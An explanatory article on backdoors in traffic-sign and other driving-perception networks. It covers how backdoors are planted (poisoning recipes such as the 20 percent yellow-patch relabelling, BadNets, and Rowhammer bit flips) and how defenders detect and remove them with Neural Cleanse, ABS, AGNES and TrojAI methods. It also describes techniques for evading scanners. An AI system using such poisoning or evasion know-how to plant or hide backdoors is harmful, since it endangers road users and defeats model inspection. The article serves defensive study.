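# Removing backdoors from driving-perception networks by retraining when the trigger is unknown

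## What a backdoor in a driving-perception model is and how one is planted

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes an irrelevant feature change the network's output in a consistent way. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might output "stop" for any sign with a small yellow sticker but name other signs correctly. The sticker is the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, and "stop" is the target class, which the network outputs when the trigger is present. A backdoor is intentional if an attacker planted it and accidental if it arose in ordinary training because the training pictures happened to tie an irrelevant feature to a class.

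Backdoors are a practical problem because developers commonly use networks trained by third parties. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) notes that they do this because training a large network takes a long time, and that they use the finished network whole or as part of a bigger system, for instance to handle perception. They get the weights but usually not the training data. One way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the network on pictures chosen to weaken the backdoor rule while preserving everything else the network has learned. If the developers knew that the trigger was a yellow sticker, they could paste it on correctly labeled pictures and train on those. Retraining is harder when the trigger is unknown and the network may not have a backdoor at all.

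### Perception networks and how they learn

A perception network turns camera images into a description of the road. A classifier takes a cropped image of one sign and outputs the sign's type. An object detector takes the whole camera frame, draws a box around each car, pedestrian or sign, and labels each box. A lane finder outputs the course of the lane markings. *Backdoor Mitigation in Deep Neural Networks via Strategic Retraining* (Dhonthi, Hahn and Hashemi, 2022) treats all of these as safety-critical because a wrong output can cause an accident. According to *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), deep neural networks now do most of the traffic-sign recognition in autonomous vehicles.

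A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The picture enters as a list of numbers, the colour intensities of its pixels. Each layer of the network consists of neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. In symbols, the activations of layer i are

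a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where w holds the weights, b the biases, and φ is the non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the whole picture, so the same filter picks up an edge or a patch of colour wherever it lies. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the class with the highest value is the output.

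During training, the developer feeds the network pictures with known labels, and a number called the loss measures how far the output is from the right label. Over many passes through the data, the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't separate good reasons for an answer from bad ones, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether that feature is the number on a speed-limit sign or a smudge in the corner of the picture.

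A common test bed for sign classifiers is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). To build it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) drove around Germany in daylight, recorded about ten hours of video, and cut from it 51,840 pictures of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. They kept 30 pictures of each sign from the car's approach, so the same sign is small and coarse in some pictures and large and blurred in others. All the pictures of a physical sign are in either the training data or the test data, so a network can't score well by memorising a particular signpost. The classes differ in size, and speed limits make up about a third of the signs. Each picture contains one sign with a border of about 10 percent around it, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, so some background is always visible.

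By 2012, the task was close to solved on clean pictures. On the 12,630 test pictures, human volunteers averaged 98.84 percent accuracy, and the best entry, a committee of convolutional networks, reached 99.46 percent.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a network with a backdoor using two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the trigger on which the backdoor takes effect.

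Papers differ on which errors count towards the attack success rate (ASR). Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, count only images that end up in the target class. Wang, Yao and colleagues do the same in *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential defence. Dhonthi and colleagues count any misclassification. The choice can change the ASR considerably. The smallest of Dhonthi and colleagues' unpoisoned networks classifies 87.99 percent of the GTSRB test images correctly, so a sticker with no effect would still score an ASR of about 12 percent if any error counts, but close to zero if only the target class, "stop", counts.

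A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change computed to fool a network on one particular image. A backdoor's trigger works on almost any image, and someone or something must have put the rule into the network beforehand. An attacker can also compute a single patch that fools a clean network on many images. Gao and colleagues call this universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor, because it exploits a property that clean networks have too. They note that an attacker can choose a trigger freely, whereas the patch depends on the model, and that a trigger usually succeeds far more often. The similarity still causes trouble for defenders, because someone who searches a network for triggers may well find a patch that nobody planted.

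### The stamping formula

To put a trigger on an image, researchers use a formula that Wang and colleagues state in general form:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here x is the original image, d is the pattern (the colours of the trigger), and m is the mask, a map that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel keeps its original colour where m is 0, takes the pattern's colour where m is 1, and blends the two for values in between. The same mask value applies to a pixel's red, green and blue channels.

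Take a yellow patch with the colour (250, 220, 0), where the three numbers are the intensities of red, green and blue on a scale up to 255. Three pixels of a sign might then change like this:

| Pixel | Original x | Mask m | Result x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rim, outside the patch | (180, 30, 40) | 0 | (180, 30, 40) |
| Red rim, at the soft edge of the patch | (180, 30, 40) | 0.5 | (215, 125, 20) |
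| White face, under the patch | (240, 240, 240) | 1 | (250, 220, 0) |

In the middle row, for example, the red value is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 250 = 215.

The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask over all pixels. In their GTSRB experiment, Wang and colleagues used a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 32 × 32 image, so the mask was 1 at 16 pixels and 0 at the other 1,008, and the size was 16.

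The formula covers stickers and watermarks well, as well as a faint tint, which is a small m over the whole picture. It is poorly suited to triggers such as "the sign stands in front of a field" or "the weather is cloudy", because no fixed set of pixels makes a field or a cloudy day. Methods that look for a trigger in the form of an m and a d have the same limit.

### Poisoning a set of traffic signs

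The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the network learns the attacker's rule. Dhonthi and colleagues did this to produce networks on which to test their repair, and their recipe is typical. They put a yellow patch on 20 percent of 35,228 GTSRB training pictures, roughly 7,000, and changed the label of every patched picture to "stop", whatever sign it showed. They treated a separate validation set (held-out pictures for checking progress) the same way. They then trained on the altered data in the ordinary way, which plants the backdoor without the attacker editing any weights directly.

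The poisoned data has 43 classes, so an average class holds a bit over 2 percent of the pictures. If stop signs are about as common as the average, most of the pictures labeled "stop" now show some other sign with a yellow patch on it. Because the sign in those pictures could be anything, it doesn't help predict the label, whereas the patch predicts it perfectly. Every weight change that makes "yellow patch" count towards "stop" lowers the loss on thousands of pictures at once.

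*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks and found that it fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, which suggests that the backdoor is easier to learn than the real task. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found the same in most cases, and the effect was stronger with more poisoned examples or a more conspicuous trigger. The exception was small patches, whose loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, perhaps because the random changes made to each picture during training disturb a tiny patch. The network still ended up with a high ASR, so a backdoor does not need to be learned fast, and it seems to be enough that the patch always comes with the same label.

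Poisoning barely changes clean accuracy. Dhonthi and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on clean and on poisoned data. On ordinary test pictures, the clean versions scored 87.99, 90.10 and 91.53 percent, and the poisoned versions 87.93, 91.54 and 91.94 percent, so two of the three did slightly better after poisoning. With the white square as the trigger, Wang and colleagues got an attack success rate of 97.40 percent and a clean accuracy of 96.51 percent, compared with 96.83 percent for a clean network.

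This happens for two reasons. First, ordinary pictures contain no patch, so the backdoor rule stays inactive and does not interfere with recognising signs. Second, a network usually has enough capacity to learn both the backdoor rule and the rules for recognising signs. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) cites earlier work showing that neural networks can learn practically any labelling of their training data, even a nonsensical one. Learning a few thousand mislabelled signs takes little capacity by comparison.

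### BadNets and the Swedish signs

The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* dates the start of this line of research to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). There are older examples, and Gao and colleagues trace the idea to 2013, but papers began appearing in large numbers in 2017.

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and gets back trained weights. The user does not fully trust the firm, so they test the network on pictures the firm has never seen and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious firm can pass this check with a backdoored network because the user's pictures do not contain the trigger.

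BadNets tested the attack first on handwritten digits and then on American road signs. The road-sign test used 8,612 pictures in three broad classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings) and a detector that both finds and classifies the signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Stop signs with the trigger were labelled "speed limit".

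| Network | Clean accuracy, average (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Stop signs with trigger classified as speed limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues correctly stress that the backdoored networks' average accuracy is close to the clean network's. But in the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 12 points lower. A user who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious, but only with some idea of what a clean network would score.

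They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that a trigger added digitally can also work as a physical sticker. In another version of the attack, the trigger led to a random wrong class, and the network classified only 1.3 percent of triggered signs correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0 percent of the same pictures correctly, so the sticker alone does little to reduce accuracy.

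Three groups of neurons in that network's last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The rest of the layer behaved as before. This matters for repair because it suggests that a backdoor can occupy a fairly distinct part of a network that a defender could look for.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. They adapted the backdoored American network to Swedish signs, which come in five classes, as a Swedish user who had downloaded it might. They used a common method, which keeps the convolutional layers that extract shapes and colours and retrains only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn those features into a class. All the Swedish training pictures were clean. The new network scored 74.9 percent on clean signs, slightly more than the 72.7 percent of a network adapted from an American one without the backdoor. With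 the trigger, its accuracy dropped to 61.6 percent, while the other network stayed at 70.2 percent. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the backdoored American network still responded to it.

The attacker can strengthen this effect by increasing the weights that feed those neurons before releasing the network. Multiplying them by 20 lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1 percent, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3 percent. The 25 percent drop in the paper's abstract is for this strengthened version, and it matches the gap between 45.1 percent and the 70.2 percent accuracy of the network without the backdoor.

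It would be easy to take this as proof that retraining does not remove backdoors, and I think it is weaker than that.

The user in this experiment was adapting the network to a new task, not trying to repair it. They left the convolutional layers unchanged, including the neurons that detect the trigger. No training picture contained the trigger, so the new layers had no training to ignore it. Even so, the backdoor's effect shrank considerably. The American network with the random-class trigger, in which the trigger neurons had been found, classified 1.3 percent of triggered signs correctly, while the Swedish network classified 61.6 percent correctly. The experiment still shows that adapting a network to a new task cannot be assumed to remove a backdoor.

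### Other ways in, and triggers that nobody chose

A firm hired to train a model can plant a backdoor by altering the data, settings or weights. Other attackers can do it without access to the user's training data. They can add a backdoor to a popular published model and upload the result as an improved version. They can also change the stored weights directly, even after the model is in use. *TBT* (2019) proposed doing this by flipping a few bits in the computer's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. *ROBBIN* (2026) explains that this is difficult because only about 0.05 percent of memory cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from device to device, and unwanted flips elsewhere can wreck the model. A backdoor added this way once the model is in the car escapes any earlier inspection or repair.

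A trigger can also be something other than a sticker on a sign. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud and traffic cones as triggers, and tried the cones in four real driving scenes. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes how a pattern printed on the road surface could set off a backdoor in a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel of the camera image.

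*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of training pictures. If every picture from a cloudy day carries the label of the target class, the network can learn to predict that class whenever the weather is cloudy, so cloudy weather becomes the trigger.

A backdoor can also arise without an attacker. Dhonthi and colleagues give the example of signs that warn of wild animals, which usually stand in the countryside, while signs for pedestrian crossings usually stand in towns. A network trained on correctly labelled pictures of these signs may learn the background instead of the sign, and then output "wild animal crossing" for a different sign on a rural road. This example is an illustration, not a measured result, but the mechanism is the same as with the yellow patch, since in both cases learning a feature that predicts the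 label lowers the loss.

### What the defender has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power to test and modify the network. Because the defender has the network's weights, they can feed in any picture, read any neuron's activation and continue the training. The labelled pictures, called the clean set, are typically few compared with the original training data, which the defender either never received or has reason to distrust. Dhonthi and colleagues leave the training data out of their repair because it may contain the poisoned pictures.

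The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it makes the network predict, or whether there is a backdoor at all. A repair should therefore also avoid damaging a clean network.

Someone who has downloaded a sign classifier can compute its clean accuracy from their clean set, before and after any repair, but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without pictures that contain the real trigger. Researchers can report the ASR for a backdoor they planted because they know its trigger.

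## Looking for a trigger of unknown shape

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can try to compute a pattern that works like it, using only the network and a few clean images. This is called trigger reconstruction. If it works, the defender learns which class the backdoor targets and can retrain the network against the reconstructed pattern.

### Why testing and guessing fail

Testing on more ordinary pictures doesn't help, because the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. An earlier paper on backdoor attacks suggested looking for a backdoor by checking whether the network's ordinary mistakes land on the target class more often than on the others. When Wang and colleagues tried this check on their backdoored traffic-sign network, it consistently failed.

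Trying out patterns is also hopeless, in this case because there are too many of them. Suppose the defender knew that the trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 image. The patch fits in 29 × 29 = 841 positions. If each of its 16 pixels were black or white, there would be 2^16 = 65,536 patterns and about 55 million combinations of pattern and position, which a computer could get through. With eight possible colours per pixel, there would be about 2.4 × 10^17 combinations, and testing them at a million images per second would take about 7,500 years. Real pixels have 256 levels in each of three colour channels, so there are 2^384, or roughly 4 × 10^115, possible patterns for a patch of this size in a single position.

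These counts slightly overstate the difficulty, because a pattern close to the trigger often works too. Wang and colleagues point out that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger. But the defender also doesn't know the size of the patch, or whether the trigger is a patch at all.

A search is possible because a network outputs a number for each class, not just a class name. For any picture, the defender can compute how much the value for "stop" would rise if a given pixel became slightly redder or darker. Training uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The defender can therefore adjust the picture step by step towards a pattern that makes the network output "stop".

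### Neural Cleanse and the smallest mask

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every picture to a given class, and repeats the search for each class. To make a clean network classify every sign as "stop", the pattern would probably have to cover a good part of each sign with something that looks like a stop sign. In a network with a backdoor, a trigger of a few pixels is enough. The smallest pattern for the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, while the smallest pattern for any other class should be much larger.

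The search uses the stamping formula from the previous section, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d, with the mask m and the pattern d as the unknowns. For a class t, it looks for the m and d that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images x. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the stamped image, and the loss ℓ measures how far this output is from class t. The term |m| is the size of the mask, and the number λ sets how much size matters. If it is too small, the search returns a large pattern that works. If it is too large, the result is a tiny pattern that doesn't. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99 percent of the clean images to class t. They also let the mask take values between 0 and 1, because the search needs to change it by small amounts.

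They run this once for every class, which gives 43 masks for a German sign classifier. The remaining task is to decide whether one of the masks is suspiciously small. For this they take the median of all the mask sizes, and then the median of the distances from that median, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The score of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as suspicious if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Medians work well here because a single extreme mask, which a backdoor should produce, barely changes them.

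Here is an example with nine classes and invented mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 14 | 64 | 5.40 |
| Yield | 62 | 16 | 1.35 |
| No entry | 70 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Speed limit 30 | 75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Speed limit 50 | 78 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Priority road | 80 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Roadworks | 84 | 6 | 0.51 |
| Wild animals | 91 | 13 | 1.10 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 96 | 18 | 1.52 |

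The median size is 78 and the median distance from it is 8, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 8 ≈ 11.86. "Stop" scores 64 / 11.86 = 5.40, and the method flags it. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the mask for "stop" had come out at 58, it would still be the smallest of the nine, but its score would be 20 / 11.86 = 1.69, and the network would pass as clean.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored networks had a class with a score above 3, and no class in the matching clean networks reached 2. In the traffic-sign network, the method flagged only the target class, and the reconstructed mask lay in the same corner as the real white square, with a size of 14.71 compared with the square's 16.

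The cut-off of 2 calls for some caution because it can flag classes that the backdoor doesn't target. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, an average of one class per clean network with 43 classes. The clean networks in the test had fewer flagged classes than that, so the sizes apparently spread less towards the low end. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the real target.

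The reconstructed pattern for the traffic signs differed from the real trigger. It contained many pixels that weren't white. In some other networks, the reconstructed pattern lacked a few of the trigger's pixels, because the size penalty removes any pixel that the backdoor doesn't need. The traffic-sign pattern still affected the inside of the network much like the real trigger. The neurons most involved in the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the reconstructed pattern and 304 with the real trigger.

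The match was much worse for two face-recognition networks whose attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons. In one of them, the real trigger's size was 3,481, while the reconstructed mask's was 311 and it was in a different part of the image. Both activated the backdoor. So the search finds a compact pattern that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the attacker's pattern. The difference hardly matters for detection but matters more for repair, because Wang and colleagues retrain the network on the pattern they found.

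### ABS and the forced neuron

Neural Cleanse uses only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines the neurons inside it. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the medical practice of applying a current to part of the brain and observing how the patient responds. It is based on the idea that a successful backdoor usually leaves at least one compromised neuron, an inner unit that pushes the output to one class when its activation takes certain values, whatever the picture shows.

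ABS needs only one clean picture per class. It runs a picture through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's activation over a range of values, holding the rest of that layer at the recorded values, and computes the network's output each time. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. When ABS raises it to about 70, the output for the class "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and exceeds the outputs for the other classes.

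If a network's neurons turn negative numbers into zero, the graph of the output against the forced value is made of straight segments. Liu and colleagues could compute every bend exactly, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and their exact version took hours on a large network. ABS therefore samples the graph at intervals and adds points wherever three neighbouring ones don't lie roughly on a line, to avoid missing a narrow peak.

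ABS then ranks the neurons. For each neuron and each class, it measures how far the neuron can raise the class's output on each picture, and keeps the smallest rise. A backdoor should work on every picture, so one picture without a rise is enough to rule a neuron out. For each neuron, ABS then subtracts the second-largest of these class values from the largest. A neuron that responds to a red rim might raise the output of a dozen sign classes at once, and the subtraction lowers its rank.

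A high rank still doesn't prove that a neuron is compromised, because forcing a neuron's activation can put the network in a state that no picture would produce. Liu and colleagues found an example in a network for handwritten digits, where an ordinary neuron looked as suspicious as a compromised one under stimulation. No picture they had, with or without the trigger, raised the ordinary neuron's activation above 1.8, where it had no effect on the output. The trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

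For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS therefore tries to reconstruct an input pattern that activates it. The search minimises

w1 · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w2 · (activation of the chosen neuron) + w3 · |m|

where the w's are fixed weights, and it adds a heavy penalty if the mask grows beyond a set limit. The first term is there because neurons in a well-trained network usually respond to overlapping parts of the picture. One can't raise an ordinary neuron far without disturbing its neighbours, and their effect then cancels the push towards the class. A compromised neuron responds to the trigger largely on its own.

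Finally, ABS stamps the reconstructed pattern on the 70 percent of clean pictures that it did not use for the reconstruction. It then measures the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of these pictures that the network assigns to the suspected target class. If the ASR is far above the values that ABS gets from 100 randomly chosen neurons, ABS classifies the network as backdoored.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, at a time when most defences had faced fewer than ten. They built 170 of the backdoored networks themselves, with nine triggers that included coloured squares, irregular shapes, faint changes across the whole picture and two Instagram filters. The other seven came from earlier papers, among them the three American road-sign networks from BadNets. This is how far apart the scores were for the German signs and for CIFAR-10, a set of small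 pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes:

| Pictures and network type | Highest ASR of a reconstructed pattern in 20 clean networks (%) | Lowest ASR for any trigger type in the backdoored networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German signs, NiN | 33 | 97 |
| German signs, VGG | 65 | 95 |
| German signs, ResNet110 | 53 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 60 | 90 |

For the sign classifiers, the gap between the scores of backdoored and clean networks is so wide that almost any cut-off would separate them. On CIFAR-10 the gap shrinks to 10 points in the worst case, although only two of the 20 clean VGG networks scored as high as 80 percent. The lowest score for any backdoored network was 77 percent, for the BadNets network with the bomb sticker, whose clean counterpart scored 5 percent.

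ABS was also much faster. With one picture per class, it took about 26 minutes for the largest sign classifier, while Neural Cleanse took 14 hours because it runs a full search for each of the 43 classes.

The paper's comparison of detection rates is less convincing than it looks, because Liu and colleagues measure the two methods differently. They report the share of backdoored networks in which Neural Cleanse flagged the target class, but the average attack success rate of the reconstructed patterns for ABS. The gap between clean and backdoored networks is better evidence for ABS than those percentages.

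Liu and colleagues state that ABS depends on two assumptions. One is that each target class has a single trigger, which works on pictures of any other class. When they tried ABS on a network in which each trigger only made the network mistake one particular class for another, it found nine of the ten backdoors. But it also found a pattern with an ASR of 100 percent in a clean network, because a pattern that only has to fool one class is much easier to find.

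The other assumption is that stimulating one neuron is enough to expose the backdoor. An attacker who knows about ABS could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons. Liu and colleagues trained such networks in three ways, for instance by penalising differences between the activations with and without the trigger. ABS still detected them all, but only when it examined the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. This is only partly reassuring, because the same people designed the attacks and the defence, and they expect that more elaborate attacks could break the assumption.

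ABS also limits the size of the mask in its search, normally to 6 percent of the image, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to trigger size. With that limit and a trigger covering 25 percent of the image, the reconstructed pattern had an ASR of only 40 percent. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the ASR was 85 percent or more. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size could set a high limit, but that also makes it easier to find a pattern that works on a clean network, and the test with larger limits included only backdoored networks.

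Liu and colleagues came closest to the defender's real situation when they scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing their history. In one of the 15 networks that guess a person's age, they found a pattern that sent 88 percent of the test pictures to the group aged 25 to 32. For the other 14, the figures ranged from 11 to 57 percent. They call the network fairly suspicious, or at least faulty, but nobody could say whether someone had planted a backdoor in it.

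### How the search goes wrong

The best-studied weakness of Neural Cleanse is that it misses large triggers. In Liu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4 percent of the image, 40 percent of those that covered 6 percent, and none of the larger ones. Wang and colleagues had reported a much higher limit in their own test on traffic signs, where detection worked for white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels, or 19 percent of the image.

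They attribute the limit to the masks of the other classes. A trigger is detectable as long as it is clearly smaller than the patterns that clean classes need, and these tend to be larger in networks with many classes. This fits the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the German signs, which have 43. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also detected triggers of up to 18 percent on handwritten digits, which also have ten classes. Neither 6 nor 19 percent is a fixed limit of the method, and a defender can't look up the limit for a new network.

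The number of clean pictures also matters. Neural Cleanse was tested on sign classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained with pixel triggers covering about 6 percent of the picture. It found the target class in 60 to 78 percent of the networks when it could use the full training set, but in only 22 to 33 percent when it had one picture per class. With so few pictures, it is easy to find a small pattern that fools all of them but may not fool others.

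A search can also find a pattern that changes the network's output but isn't the planted trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle that made the network classify any picture as "airplane". When they ran Neural Cleanse on that class from different random starting points, it returned something close to the rectangle 60 percent of the time and a shape that looked like a wing the other 40 percent. A wing is a real feature of airplanes, and painting one onto a frog pushes the output towards "airplane". ABS had the same problem in clean networks, where its highest-scoring patterns looked like antlers and changed the output to "deer".

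For a sign classifier, the equivalent of a wing might be part of a red octagon. A person looking at the reconstructed pattern could distinguish this from a yellow square, but patterns that look like coloured noise are harder to judge.

Neural Cleanse also has trouble with triggers that the stamping formula can't describe. One of the filters that Liu and colleagues used makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, so the change at each pixel depends on the pixel's original color. Even with the full training set, Neural Cleanse found only 17 to 33 percent of the filter backdoors. The formula also can't describe a trigger that slightly warps the image.

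For these cases, ABS replaces the stamping formula with one that computes each new pixel as a mixture of the old pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings, and it searches for the right mixture. This was enough for both filters, but they are simple. Liu and colleagues leave more complex transformations to future work, and a trigger such as "the sign stands in front of a field" is very different from any mixture of neighbouring pixels.

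The outlier test stopped working when Wang and colleagues put backdoors for more than eight of the 43 sign classes into one network, because small masks were no longer unusual. The search itself still reconstructed every trigger. When they gave a single class nine triggers, white squares in nine positions, one run of the search found only one of them. If a trigger works only on certain signs, such as speed-limit signs, the defender has to search every pair of an original and a target class. This takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43, although Wang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the number.

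### AGNES and the TrojAI programme

*AGNES* (Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues, 2023), from the same group as the traffic-sign study, builds on ABS because ABS needs no prior knowledge of the type of trigger. ABS is slow because it examines every neuron in turn, and its list of candidates contains many false alarms. *AGNES* aims to fix both of these practical problems.

AGNES first groups the neurons in each layer by how similar their activations are on clean pictures, then stimulates only the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster. Neurons that respond to the trigger should have low, similar activations on clean pictures, so they should end up in the same cluster. Dhonthi and colleagues compared activations with and without the trigger in one backdoored network and found that they did. The method could still fail, for instance if the neuron at the centre of that cluster is an ordinary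 one that is seldom active, because AGNES would then stimulate it instead of the compromised ones.

AGNES also stimulates convolutional layers differently from ABS. In these layers, each filter produces a grid of activations, one for every position in the picture. ABS sets the entire grid to the same high value, which no real picture would do, while AGNES changes only the positions it has selected. For small networks, AGNES can also merge each cluster into one neuron before the stimulation, which makes the network smaller.

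AGNES then uses the reconstruction step from ABS. Dhonthi and colleagues report that AGNES was faster and more accurate than other methods in many of their traffic-sign tests. But as in the traffic-sign study, they count any wrong output as a success for the pattern, which is the more lenient way to measure the ASR. Like ABS, AGNES also assumes that stimulating single neurons exposes the backdoor.

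The largest body of evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that the research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2019. It gave research teams large numbers of clean and backdoored networks, then tested their detection programs on networks the teams hadn't seen. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), names trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in these contests, especially as the networks grew larger.

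The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network on any images. One version adds up the weights that lead into each output class. A backdoored network has to assign every kind of sign to the target class when the trigger is present, so that class's sum tends to be unusually high. The check takes almost no time. But the normal spread of these sums differs between types of network, so the defender would ideally set the threshold using many comparable networks already known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI could supply those, but someone with a single downloaded sign classifier usually doesn't have them. Reese and colleagues add that weight analysis got much worse on large networks and that, unlike trigger reconstruction, it doesn't give the defender a trigger to inspect.

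Several TrojAI teams worked on the weaknesses of Neural Cleanse and ABS. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent by not searching every class to the end. It works on one class at a time and favors classes whose mask is already small or is shrinking quickly. It chooses partly at random so that it doesn't permanently drop a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first. In one network, the mask for the real target class was still larger than many others in the fifth round of the search.

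Ex-Ray checks whether a reconstructed pattern is only a natural difference between two classes, such as wings or antlers. It finds the neurons that distinguish the classes in ordinary pictures by swapping activations between pictures of each class until the outputs also swap. It then does the same for pictures with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as a natural difference. Adding this check raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percent and of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent.

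Other teams searched for triggers without a fixed pixel pattern. FeatureRE looks for the trigger's trace in the network's inner activations as well as in the pixels, and it reached 93 percent detection accuracy across several attacks. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the whole image at the same time. One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, that evaded gradient-based searches by changing how the network's output varies around pictures with the trigger.

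Reese and colleagues are fairly cautious about a defender's prospects. Techniques that worked for one kind of task often failed on another and needed a lot of rework. Ordinary networks also turned out to contain exploitable shortcuts, which makes it harder to tell a flawed network from a sabotaged one. The outlook is better for a classifier of small sign pictures than for most systems, because trigger reconstruction has its longest record in a similar setting. However, the TrojAI organisers planted the backdoors in their networks by known recipes, and nobody has a comparable collection of networks from real attackers.

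### What the theory rules out

All of these methods deal with attackers who plant fairly simple rules. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attacker with full control over training could achieve against any defender with realistic computing power.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It hides a digital signature check inside the network, like the one a phone uses to verify that an update comes from its maker. With a secret key, the attacker can alter any picture slightly so that it passes the check, and the network then outputs the class the attacker wants. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one picture that the backdoored network and the original classify differently.

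This guarantee holds against defenders who can only feed in pictures and read the outputs, as a carmaker might with a sealed camera module. In that setting, Neural Cleanse and any other search through inputs would be useless. The guarantee does not cover a defender who has the weights and can look for the hidden check.

A stronger result in the same paper covers such a defender. Even with the weights and the training data, they can't feasibly tell the backdoored network from a clean one, provided that a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. But the proof applies to networks with random inner features, where training adjusts only the final layer and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A modern sign classifier learns the filters in all its layers from data, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

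The theorems rule out a scanner that works on every network against every attacker. If ABS finds nothing in a sign classifier, the defender can conclude only that a backdoor of the kind ABS looks for is unlikely. However, the attack in the theorems requires computing a separate alteration for each picture, which is hard to do with something stuck to a signpost. An attacker who only slips patched pictures into the training data doesn't get the theorems' guarantees.

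*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty, unrelated to cryptography. It shows that a defender who has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples can't distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about what the data should look like. In a poisoned set of traffic signs, the red octagon and the yellow patch both predict "stop", and the images and labels alone don't show which one the attacker added.

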